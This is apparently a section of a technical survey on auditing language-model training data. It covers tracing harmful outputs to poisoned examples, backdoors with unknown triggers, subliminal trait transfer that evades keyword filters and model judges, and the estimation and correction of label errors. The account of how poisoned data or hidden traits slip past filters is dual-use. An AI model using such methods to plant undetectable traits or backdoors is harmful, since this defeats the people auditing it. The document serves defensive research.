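Scoring a label works better than scoring the answer. If someone has marked the supplement answer "safe", the label's leave-one-out score may reveal the mistake. If the dataset has no safety labels, the auditor can fill the prompt with labelled examples from elsewhere and measure the probability of "harmful" for each answer. This is ordinary classification, and it can find only harm that is evident from the text. It may also work poorly when harmful examples are rare, as unsupervised methods did on Canavan and colleagues' mostly safe command sequences.

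### Tracing a harmful answer back to its source

Another approach is to wait until a trained model misbehaves and then look for the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a dataset in which the harmful examples were already known. The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 11% of 1,000 new harmful requests after training on clean data alone, and to at least 99% after training on the mixture.

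The same researchers had earlier concluded that influence functions mostly fail on large language models. Their alternative, RepT, looks at a model's internal states instead of its weights:

1. It records the model's internal state at the end of the request, which summarises what the model has read.
2. It computes the gradient for that state at the first token of the answer, which shows how the state would have to change to make the answer more probable.
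3. It joins the two into a signature, and does the same for every training example.
4. It ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the harmful answer.

The table gives the range across the three models. A random ranking would have a precision of 5%. Because there were 250 harmful examples, precision among the top 250 equals recall.

| Method | Precision, top 10 | Precision, top 250 |
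|---|---|---|
| RepT | 99–100% | 97–99% |
| LESS | 90–98% | 24–29% |
| TracIn, normalised | 64–92% | 19–24% |
| TracIn | 4–34% | 13–21% |
| influence functions | 0–4% | 10–23% |
| RapidIn | 2–5% | 5–6% |

LESS, which compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size, reliably finds a few harmful examples but misses most of the rest. Li and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with gradient methods to answer length, because short answers produce larger gradients and so can look influential whatever they contain. LESS's performance may also depend on settings. Its precision among the top 100 examples on Llama 2 7B is 43% in the paper's main results but 85% in a separate comparison in the same paper.

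RepT did nearly as well at finding false facts, a task closer to an ordinary audit than finding harmful requests. When 100 of 1,000 training examples gave silver the chemical symbol for sodium, 94% to 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest contained the error, compared with 39% to 53% for the best gradient method. RepT could also highlight the wrong symbol within an example.

The near-perfect scores are probably due in part to the test's design. The harmful requests were very different from the everyday ones in Alpaca, and half of the signature describes the request. A harder test would include harmful requests that the training data answers with a polite refusal, since these would resemble the harmful examples except in the answer. A comparison with a simple search for similar texts would also help, because all six rival methods use gradients.

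RepT also needs a harmful answer to start from. In another experiment, 5% of the examples contained a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the request. RepT found almost all of them, while the other methods did little better than guessing. But the researchers knew the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know it would see the model behave normally and have no harmful answer to trace.

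### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loves cats. They then have the teacher continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. Finally, they train a student on the remaining answers, starting from the same model but without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

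The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained one student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, and the student named the cat 87% of the time. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on everyday requests answered by a teacher that had learned the skill.

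Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait from the teachers' outputs alone. Their methods included asking another language model to judge the data and using in-context learning, but none could detect or identify the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later gave a keyword filter and GPT-4o four datasets biased towards pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and neither found any sign of bias. This result is less surprising because people and language models had already removed everything that looked related to those subjects.

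Readers may do better when the data consists of sentences instead of numbers. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference in one such dataset from subtle traces. Filtering is still unreliable. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), animal preferences passed through faithful paraphrases despite keyword filters and two model judges, though the effect was strong for only two of five animals.

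A leave-one-out score has a further problem with such data if one biased teacher wrote all of it. Every example then shares the same slight shift, so the examples make each other more probable. A hidden trait is like a systematic labelling error in this way.

### Comparing log-probabilities under two prompts

The shift becomes measurable if the auditor can guess the trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score an example by how much a trait prompt raises the log-probability of its response:

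score = log P(response | trait prompt, request) − log P(response | request).

The calculation resembles in-context PVI, but the two prompts differ in the instruction rather than in the text of the example. For preference data, a pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Suppose the prompt "You love owls" raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −60.0 to −59.2, and that of the rejected response from −55.0 to −54.9. The pair then scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, even if neither response mentions an animal.

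Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by representing each example and each system prompt as a long list of numbers. A response's log-probability is roughly the dot product of the two lists. Most examples have a small positive or negative correlation with any given trait. Each correlation means little alone, but training on a dataset made up mostly of positively correlated examples can change a model's behaviour. The researchers found such subsets in real preference data, including one that contained no Spanish but caused models trained on it to reply in Spanish.

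The score is therefore much better at testing whether a dataset came from a biased teacher than at picking out individual examples that did. If ordinary examples had an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those from a biased teacher averaged 0.2, ranking single examples by score would give an AUROC of only 0.56. But the average over 10,000 examples would have a standard error of 0.01, so the difference between the two datasets would be unmistakable.

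*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that the signal in number sequences is easy to measure with the right prompt. The average loss on sequences from animal-loving teachers was 0.52 with the model's default system prompt and 0.41 with the teacher's prompt.

To use this test, the auditor must know or guess the trait and write a prompt that expresses it. The auditor also needs a clean dataset of the same kind to judge whether an average of 0.2 is unusual. For number sequences, the auditor probably needs the teacher's original model too, because the link between cats and particular numbers seems to be largely an accident of that model's weights. In support of this explanation, Hadley and Gultepe found that adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student share made the transfer 1.3 to 1.9 times stronger.

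Testing for one named trait can also miss the main effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the log-probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours or cities. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". An auditor should therefore try a range of related prompts.

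### Searching for the prompt

Hu, Koyejo and Potts found a way to do without the guess. If a teacher wrote a dataset under a hidden system prompt, then in theory no other prompt makes the data more probable. They therefore look for the prompt *s* that minimises

average of −log P(response | request, s),

with the model's weights unchanged. This reverses the usual audit, which fixes the prompt and looks for improbable examples.

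There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the SALVE method starts with a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that need not correspond to words. It adjusts the vectors to make the dataset as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to state its system prompt in words, builds the reply sentence by sentence, and keeps the versions that make the data most probable.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the dataset and the scores of its earlier guesses, named the animal in none of 20 runs. An older method that also puts a soft prompt into words named it in 17, so most of SALVE's success comes from putting the soft prompt into words and not from the search over sentences.

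The method also worked on preference data. Hu and colleagues used the two-prompt score to select 25,000 pairs linked to flattery or malicious behaviour from a set of 740,000. For almost all of the five models they tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that revealed the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never revealed it.

SALVE's results are the best evidence that likelihood can expose a hidden signal nobody has named. But every dataset was built to contain one, and a single prompt may capture only the most prominent effect. The recovered prompts also include invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. SALVE describes the dataset but doesn't identify which examples are responsible for the signal. An auditor could rank the examples by using the recovered prompt in the two-prompt score, but nobody appears to have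 measured how well that works.

Wang and colleagues offer a test that takes less compute. It averages a model's internal states over the dataset and adds the result to the model's internal states while it answers questions. For pandas, the test predicted that the share of answers naming the animal would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 30.0%. For Reagan, it predicted 22.0%, but the actual share was 98.4%. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the share fell sharply. Wang and colleagues also chose the intervention strength that gave the best result, which an auditor who didn't know the answer could not do. An auditor would also need to think of the right subject to ask about, such as pandas.

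### Comparing weight updates from several datasets

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that looks for the trait in the student's weights. It needs datasets for several different tasks, all written by the same suspect teacher. The idea is that the teacher leaves the same trait in everything it writes, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task.

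The method, STIFLE, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights changed. It averages these changes, then gives less weight to directions in which the datasets disagree:

trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change),

where S is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets. This toy example has only two directions, and its figures are invented.

| | Trait | Shared skill |
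|---|---|---|
| change from number sequences | 1.0 | 5 |
| change from code | 1.1 | 2 |
| change from news summaries | 0.9 | 2 |
| average | 1.0 | 3 |
| variance | 0.0067 | 2 |
| average ÷ variance | 150 | 1.5 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, but dividing it by the variance makes the trait component 100 times as large as the skill component. Egan and colleagues prove that the result is close to the true trait direction if the trait appears at a similar strength in every dataset, the tasks don't depend on the trait, and the datasets are varied enough.

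They tested STIFLE on ten tasks with animal-loving teachers. Seven of the tasks were new, including listing minerals and summarizing news stories. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In the cases they highlight, this could eliminate the preference without hurting performance on the task. To find out what the direction meant, they changed the weights along it much more strongly. The model then began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. When they changed the weights even more, it produced nonsense.

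The auditor therefore doesn't have to name the trait in advance, but must know which datasets came from the same teacher. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues used one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which made their assumption that the trait is equally strong across tasks more likely to hold. They leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to future work. Like SALVE, STIFLE doesn't identify individual examples.

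Hadley and Gultepe found a possible shortcut that needs no fine-tuning. The average gradient on a biased dataset correlated with the direction they had used to bias the teacher. However, this worked for teachers they had biased by changing internal states directly, and they already knew which direction to look for.

### How general is subliminal learning?

Researchers disagree about how much of a risk this is in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the model and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests, the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training,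 but in 13% when the prompt was empty. The rate before training was 9%.

Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the pattern across ranks comes from using one learning rate for all of them. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. Training every weight transferred almost none of the trait with 25,800 examples but transferred it well with 500,000, so LoRA isn't necessary. But they report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. Their results don't overturn the finding about system prompts.

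The second disagreement is about whether teacher and student must start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

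Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, so counting numbers and comparing the counts with clean data might reveal some biased datasets. In OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal was not in the number frequencies.

For an auditor, the dispute means that finding no trait in a trial fine-tuning run applies only to that setup. The same data might transfer a trait with a different rank, system prompt or number of examples. SALVE recovered the animal even from datasets that barely affected the student, so it could give an earlier warning.

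### Which threats can each kind of test see?

The table separates tests that don't change the model's weights from those that require training. Several entries are inferences, because no study has compared these methods on the same dataset.

| Threat | Likelihood, without training | Training-based test |
|---|---|---|
| a harmful answer wrongly labelled "safe" | leave-one-out scores may flag it, unless similar examples share the mistake | tracing can find it once a model gives a similar answer |
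| a fluent harmful answer with no label | perplexity is likely to miss it | tracing can find it once a model gives a similar answer |
| a trait the auditor can name | two-prompt scores can reveal it in a dataset, but rarely in one example | a trained student may show it when asked |
| an unnamed trait throughout a dataset | SALVE can often describe it | STIFLE can find it, given several datasets from one teacher |
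| a backdoor with an unknown trigger | a strange trigger might look improbable, but an ordinary phrase would not | tracing has no bad answer to start from |

Both kinds of test can miss the last threat. They can also miss a weak trait in a small part of a large dataset, if it barely changes the average score and nobody thinks to test the trained model for it. Recording which model wrote each example would narrow the search, since an auditor could then test each teacher's output separately.

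## How should flagged examples be checked and corrected?

Suppose 200 of a dataset's 10,000 examples have wrong labels, and an auditor's cutoff flags 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, the auditor flags 980 correct labels and only 180 wrong ones, so 15.5% of the flagged labels are wrong. If there are two possible labels and the auditor flips every flagged one, the number of wrong labels rises from 200 to 1,000.

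The evidence on checking and correcting labels comes from trained models and from models asked to judge the labels, not from in-context log-likelihood, but the arithmetic applies to any score.

### Reading from the top of the list

This table shows how a stricter cutoff changes these figures, assuming the scores of correct and wrong labels each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Labels read | Errors found | Precision | Recall | Error rate among the labels added in this row |
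|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 86% | 30% | 86% |
| 217 | 119 | 55% | 59% | 40% |
| 444 | 150 | 34% | 75% | 14% |
| 1,160 | 180 | 15.5% | 90% | 4% |

The last 716 labels contain only 30 errors, about twice as many as the auditor would find by reading the same number at random. It makes sense to read in batches and stop when a batch contains too few errors to make further reading worthwhile. Real lists may have more false alarms near the top, because unusual examples with correct labels can also get very low scores.

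A second model can shorten the list before anyone reads it. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made independent mistakes, it would keep 162 of the 180 errors and 98 of the 980 false alarms, which raises precision to 62%. Real models tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so the gain is usually smaller.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used a check like this on data for training search systems. Each example has a query, some passages labeled as answering it and others labeled as not answering it. GPT-4o mini looked for passages wrongly labeled as non-answers, and GPT-4o rechecked the examples that GPT-4o mini flagged. GPT-4o confirmed 4,756 of 11,268 flagged examples in one dataset, but only 351 of 2,068 in another.

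### Testing an audit before trusting it

An auditor can plant wrong labels in a copy of the dataset and count how many the audit finds. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since random label changes are easier to find. Labels from annotators who disagreed with the final choice are a good source of such errors.

Some of the planted errors should also come in groups, such as ten similar requests with the same wrong label, because isolated errors can't show whether the audit misses a repeated mistake.

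In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A language model judge identified 97.3% of the risky examples. Training without the 6,000 examples it rated most suspicious reduced the share of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

They then used similar methods to try to trace a model's habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, to examples in ordinary fine-tuning data. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible mostly worked no better than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, in which case no small group of fine-tuning examples caused them. A planted test can't reveal this problem, because its data always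 contains examples that cause the behavior.

Comparing the errors found by two unrelated models gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 120 errors from one model's list and 100 from the other's, with 60 on both lists. If the models find errors independently, the total is about 120 × 100 / 60 = 200. The two lists contain 160 distinct errors, so both models missed about 40. If both tend to find the same easy errors, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low.

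### How many errors are in the dataset?

The error rate among flagged examples can't be used to answer this question, because those examples were flagged for looking wrong. In the table above, 55% of the top 217 labels are wrong, compared with 2% across the whole dataset.

The share of examples that the audit flags can mislead too. Li and colleagues point out that

share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision.

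The two rates are therefore equal only when recall equals precision. The top 217 labels make up 2.2% of the dataset, which is close to the error rate only because the 98 false alarms roughly balance the 81 missed errors. The other cutoffs would give estimates between 0.7% and 11.6%.

A random sample avoids this problem. If people check 300 randomly chosen examples and find 6 errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The auditor should set this sample aside so they can also use it to check whether later corrections improve the labels.

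To estimate how many errors the audit missed, the auditor needs to read some unflagged examples. Suppose the auditor reads 500 of the 9,783 labels outside the top 217 and finds 4 errors. This suggests that the unflagged labels contain about 78 errors, although anything from 21 to 200 is plausible. The audit's recall is then about 60%, and plausibly between 37% and 85%. Even if the auditor found no errors among the 500, the unflagged labels could still contain almost 60.

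Mixing flagged and unflagged examples in one queue keeps reviewers from assuming that every label is suspect. Reviewers should also judge each text before they see the recorded label or the model's suggestion, as the experts did in the study by Nahum and colleagues. Error rates estimated from small samples, like those in that study, are uncertain. The error rate in the sample from BEGIN was 21.2%, but the lower confidence limit for the whole dataset was 15.8%. For PAWS, the figures were 6.2% and 3.0%.

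### Choosing what to check with ATLAS

An auditor who keeps checking labels until the estimate looks precise enough can't rely on an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, introduced a method in October that allows the auditor to stop at any time and also chooses which labels to check. They call it ATLAS, but it has no connection with the long-context benchmark of that name. To estimate an error rate, it works as follows:

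1. It groups the records by label, and sometimes by source, and predicts each group's error rate *e* from the labels checked so far.
2. It picks a group at random. Most of the probability is proportional to M × √(e(1 − e)), where M is the number of unchecked records in the group, so large groups with uncertain labels come up more often. The rest depends on size alone.
3. An expert checks a random record from that group.
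4. It computes a new estimate for the whole dataset: predicted overall error rate + M/(N × π) × (result − e). N is the total number of records, π is the probability of picking that group, and the result is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one.
5. It updates the range of plausible error rates and returns to step 1.

Suppose 9,000 requests are labeled "harmless", with a predicted error rate of 1%, and 1,000 are labeled "harmful", with a predicted error rate of 20%. The predicted overall rate is 2.9%. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, about a quarter of the checks go to the "harmful" group, which contains a tenth of the data. Each check gives an estimate of the overall rate, which is 35% if a "harmful" label turns out to be wrong and −5% if it turns out to be correct. Single estimates are very noisy, but they average to the true rate even when the predictions are wrong.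 If 30% of the "harmful" labels are wrong and the prediction for the "harmless" group is correct, that average is 3.9%.

The method finds the plausible range by placing a running bet against each possible error rate. A bet against the true rate is fair, so its winnings rarely become large. The method rules out any rate whose bet wins more than a set limit. With the limit Lin and colleagues chose, the chance of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 4.5%, no matter when the auditor stops.

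ATLAS was tested on datasets that experts had already corrected, including 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The table gives the median number of checks needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points.

| Dataset | ATLAS | Random order, same bounds | Older method that allows stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N (photographs) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 |
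| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in news text) | 281 | 293 | 435 |

The tighter bounds account for most of the reduction in checks on the first two datasets. Choosing which records to check reduced the number by another 26% on the Kenyan data but only 4% on CleanCoNLL. A rival method had a lower median on CleanCoNLL, at 233 checks, but about a quarter of its runs failed to reach the target within 5,000.

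Another competing method sampled records in proportion to their predicted probability of being wrong, and it usually needed more than 5,000 checks on the Kenyan data. It also used different bounds, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that checking records in the best order for finding errors is a poor way to count them.

ATLAS can also prioritize the errors that matter most for a particular purpose. Landowners' payments for protecting wildlife depend partly on the Kenyan records, whose original labels overstated species diversity by 65%. Estimating the corrected diversity to within 5% took 1,625 checks with ATLAS and 2,550 in random order. A version that relies on a statistical model needed 250 checks, but it gives no guarantee that holds regardless of when checking stops.

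For a dataset with a 2% error rate, an estimate within 2 percentage points is of little use, and a tighter one requires more checks. ATLAS also assumes the experts are always right. An auditor could try using in-context scores to form the groups, since poor predictions would require more checks but wouldn't make the range invalid. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

### Delete, relabel or leave alone?

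Deletion can work well when many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues tested it in 22 settings where about 5% to 60% of the labels were wrong, removing the images that their label-swap audit flagged and retraining the model. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of images at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

Removing or relabeling flagged examples may not improve a model when the dataset has few errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that removing suspected errors never improved a classifier's AUROC, and that flipping the labels of fewer than 1% of the apps barely changed it. Many of the removed apps were difficult cases that helped the classifier learn the boundary between classes. The test labels also contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels,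 which could have hidden a real improvement.

Relabelling keeps the example and, if the new label is right, adds correct information. Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of treating the wrongly labelled passages in their search data. The table shows the average search quality (higher is better) of a small model trained on each version of the data.

| Treatment | All 16 test datasets | 7 datasets unlike the training data |
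|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| delete the whole example | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| delete only the wrongly labelled passage | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| relabel the passage as an answer | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling had an advantage here because most of the wrong labels came from assuming that unread passages were irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues did not relabel the passages that people had marked as answers.

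Yeh and Li found that removing flagged preference pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Nahum and colleagues found that flipping worked better than removal when their models were very confident, but worse for randomly chosen examples. With two possible labels, flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

If competent reviewers still disagree after checking the labelling policy, the example should usually stay in the dataset with both labels. A compromise is to give doubtful examples less weight in training. A weight of 0.5 halves an example's effect on each training step, but there is little evidence on how well reducing the weight works for doubtful labels.

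### Rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that changing a training example's answer can matter far more than changing the example's weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues tried to make four models better at declining questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used influence functions to find the 1,600 training examples (2.5% of the data) that seemed to encourage this behaviour most, and the 1,600 that seemed to discourage it most. They retrained the models after deleting each group, doubling its weight, or replacing its answers with statements that the model could not answer the question.

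Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights showed no clear pattern. Rewriting the examples had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
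|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered. This side effect was stronger when Luo and colleagues used the same approach to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests. On one set of harmful requests, its safety score rose from 0.79 to as much as 0.88. But on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

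Rewriting the answers to encourage compliance reduced the safety score on the same harmful requests to as low as 0.33, so a small number of bad rewrites can make a model much less safe. This is a good reason to have people check rewritten answers before training. The study doesn't show that rewriting is the best way to fix a wrong label, because it was about steering behaviour and most of the original answers were not labelling errors.

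### When the auditing model makes the corrections

Automatic relabelling saves the most work, but finding a wrong label is easier than replacing it with the right one. Across Li and colleagues' settings, a median of 73% of the new labels their audit proposed for wrongly labelled images were correct. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes that every detected error gets its correct label, so its results don't account for incorrect replacements.

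Better tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Nguyen et al. (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, tested a tool called Relabeler on news articles with 40% wrong labels. It correctly repaired 90% of the errors it detected, compared with 57% for a version of Docta. In tests with different kinds of errors, roughly 8.5% to 10% of the labels were still wrong afterwards. According to *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, another automatic method, SIDYP, sometimes made the data worse.

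Letting a model correct the examples it flags is risky, because it repeats whatever misunderstanding caused its false alarms. Suppose a dataset correctly labels 100 posts in a minority dialect as harmless, but the model mistakes their slang for abuse and changes 90 of the labels to "harmful". In the next round, those 90 posts appear in the prompts as examples, so the mistake looks like the dataset's labeling rule. The model then gives the wrong labels a high probability and flags the 10 labels that are still correct.

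Running the same audit again can't expose this. The auditor should keep the original labels and compare both the original and corrected labels with the hand-checked sample, which the auditing model must not be able to change. That sample needs enough posts in the dialect, since 300 random examples from a dataset of 10,000 would contain only about three of these 100.
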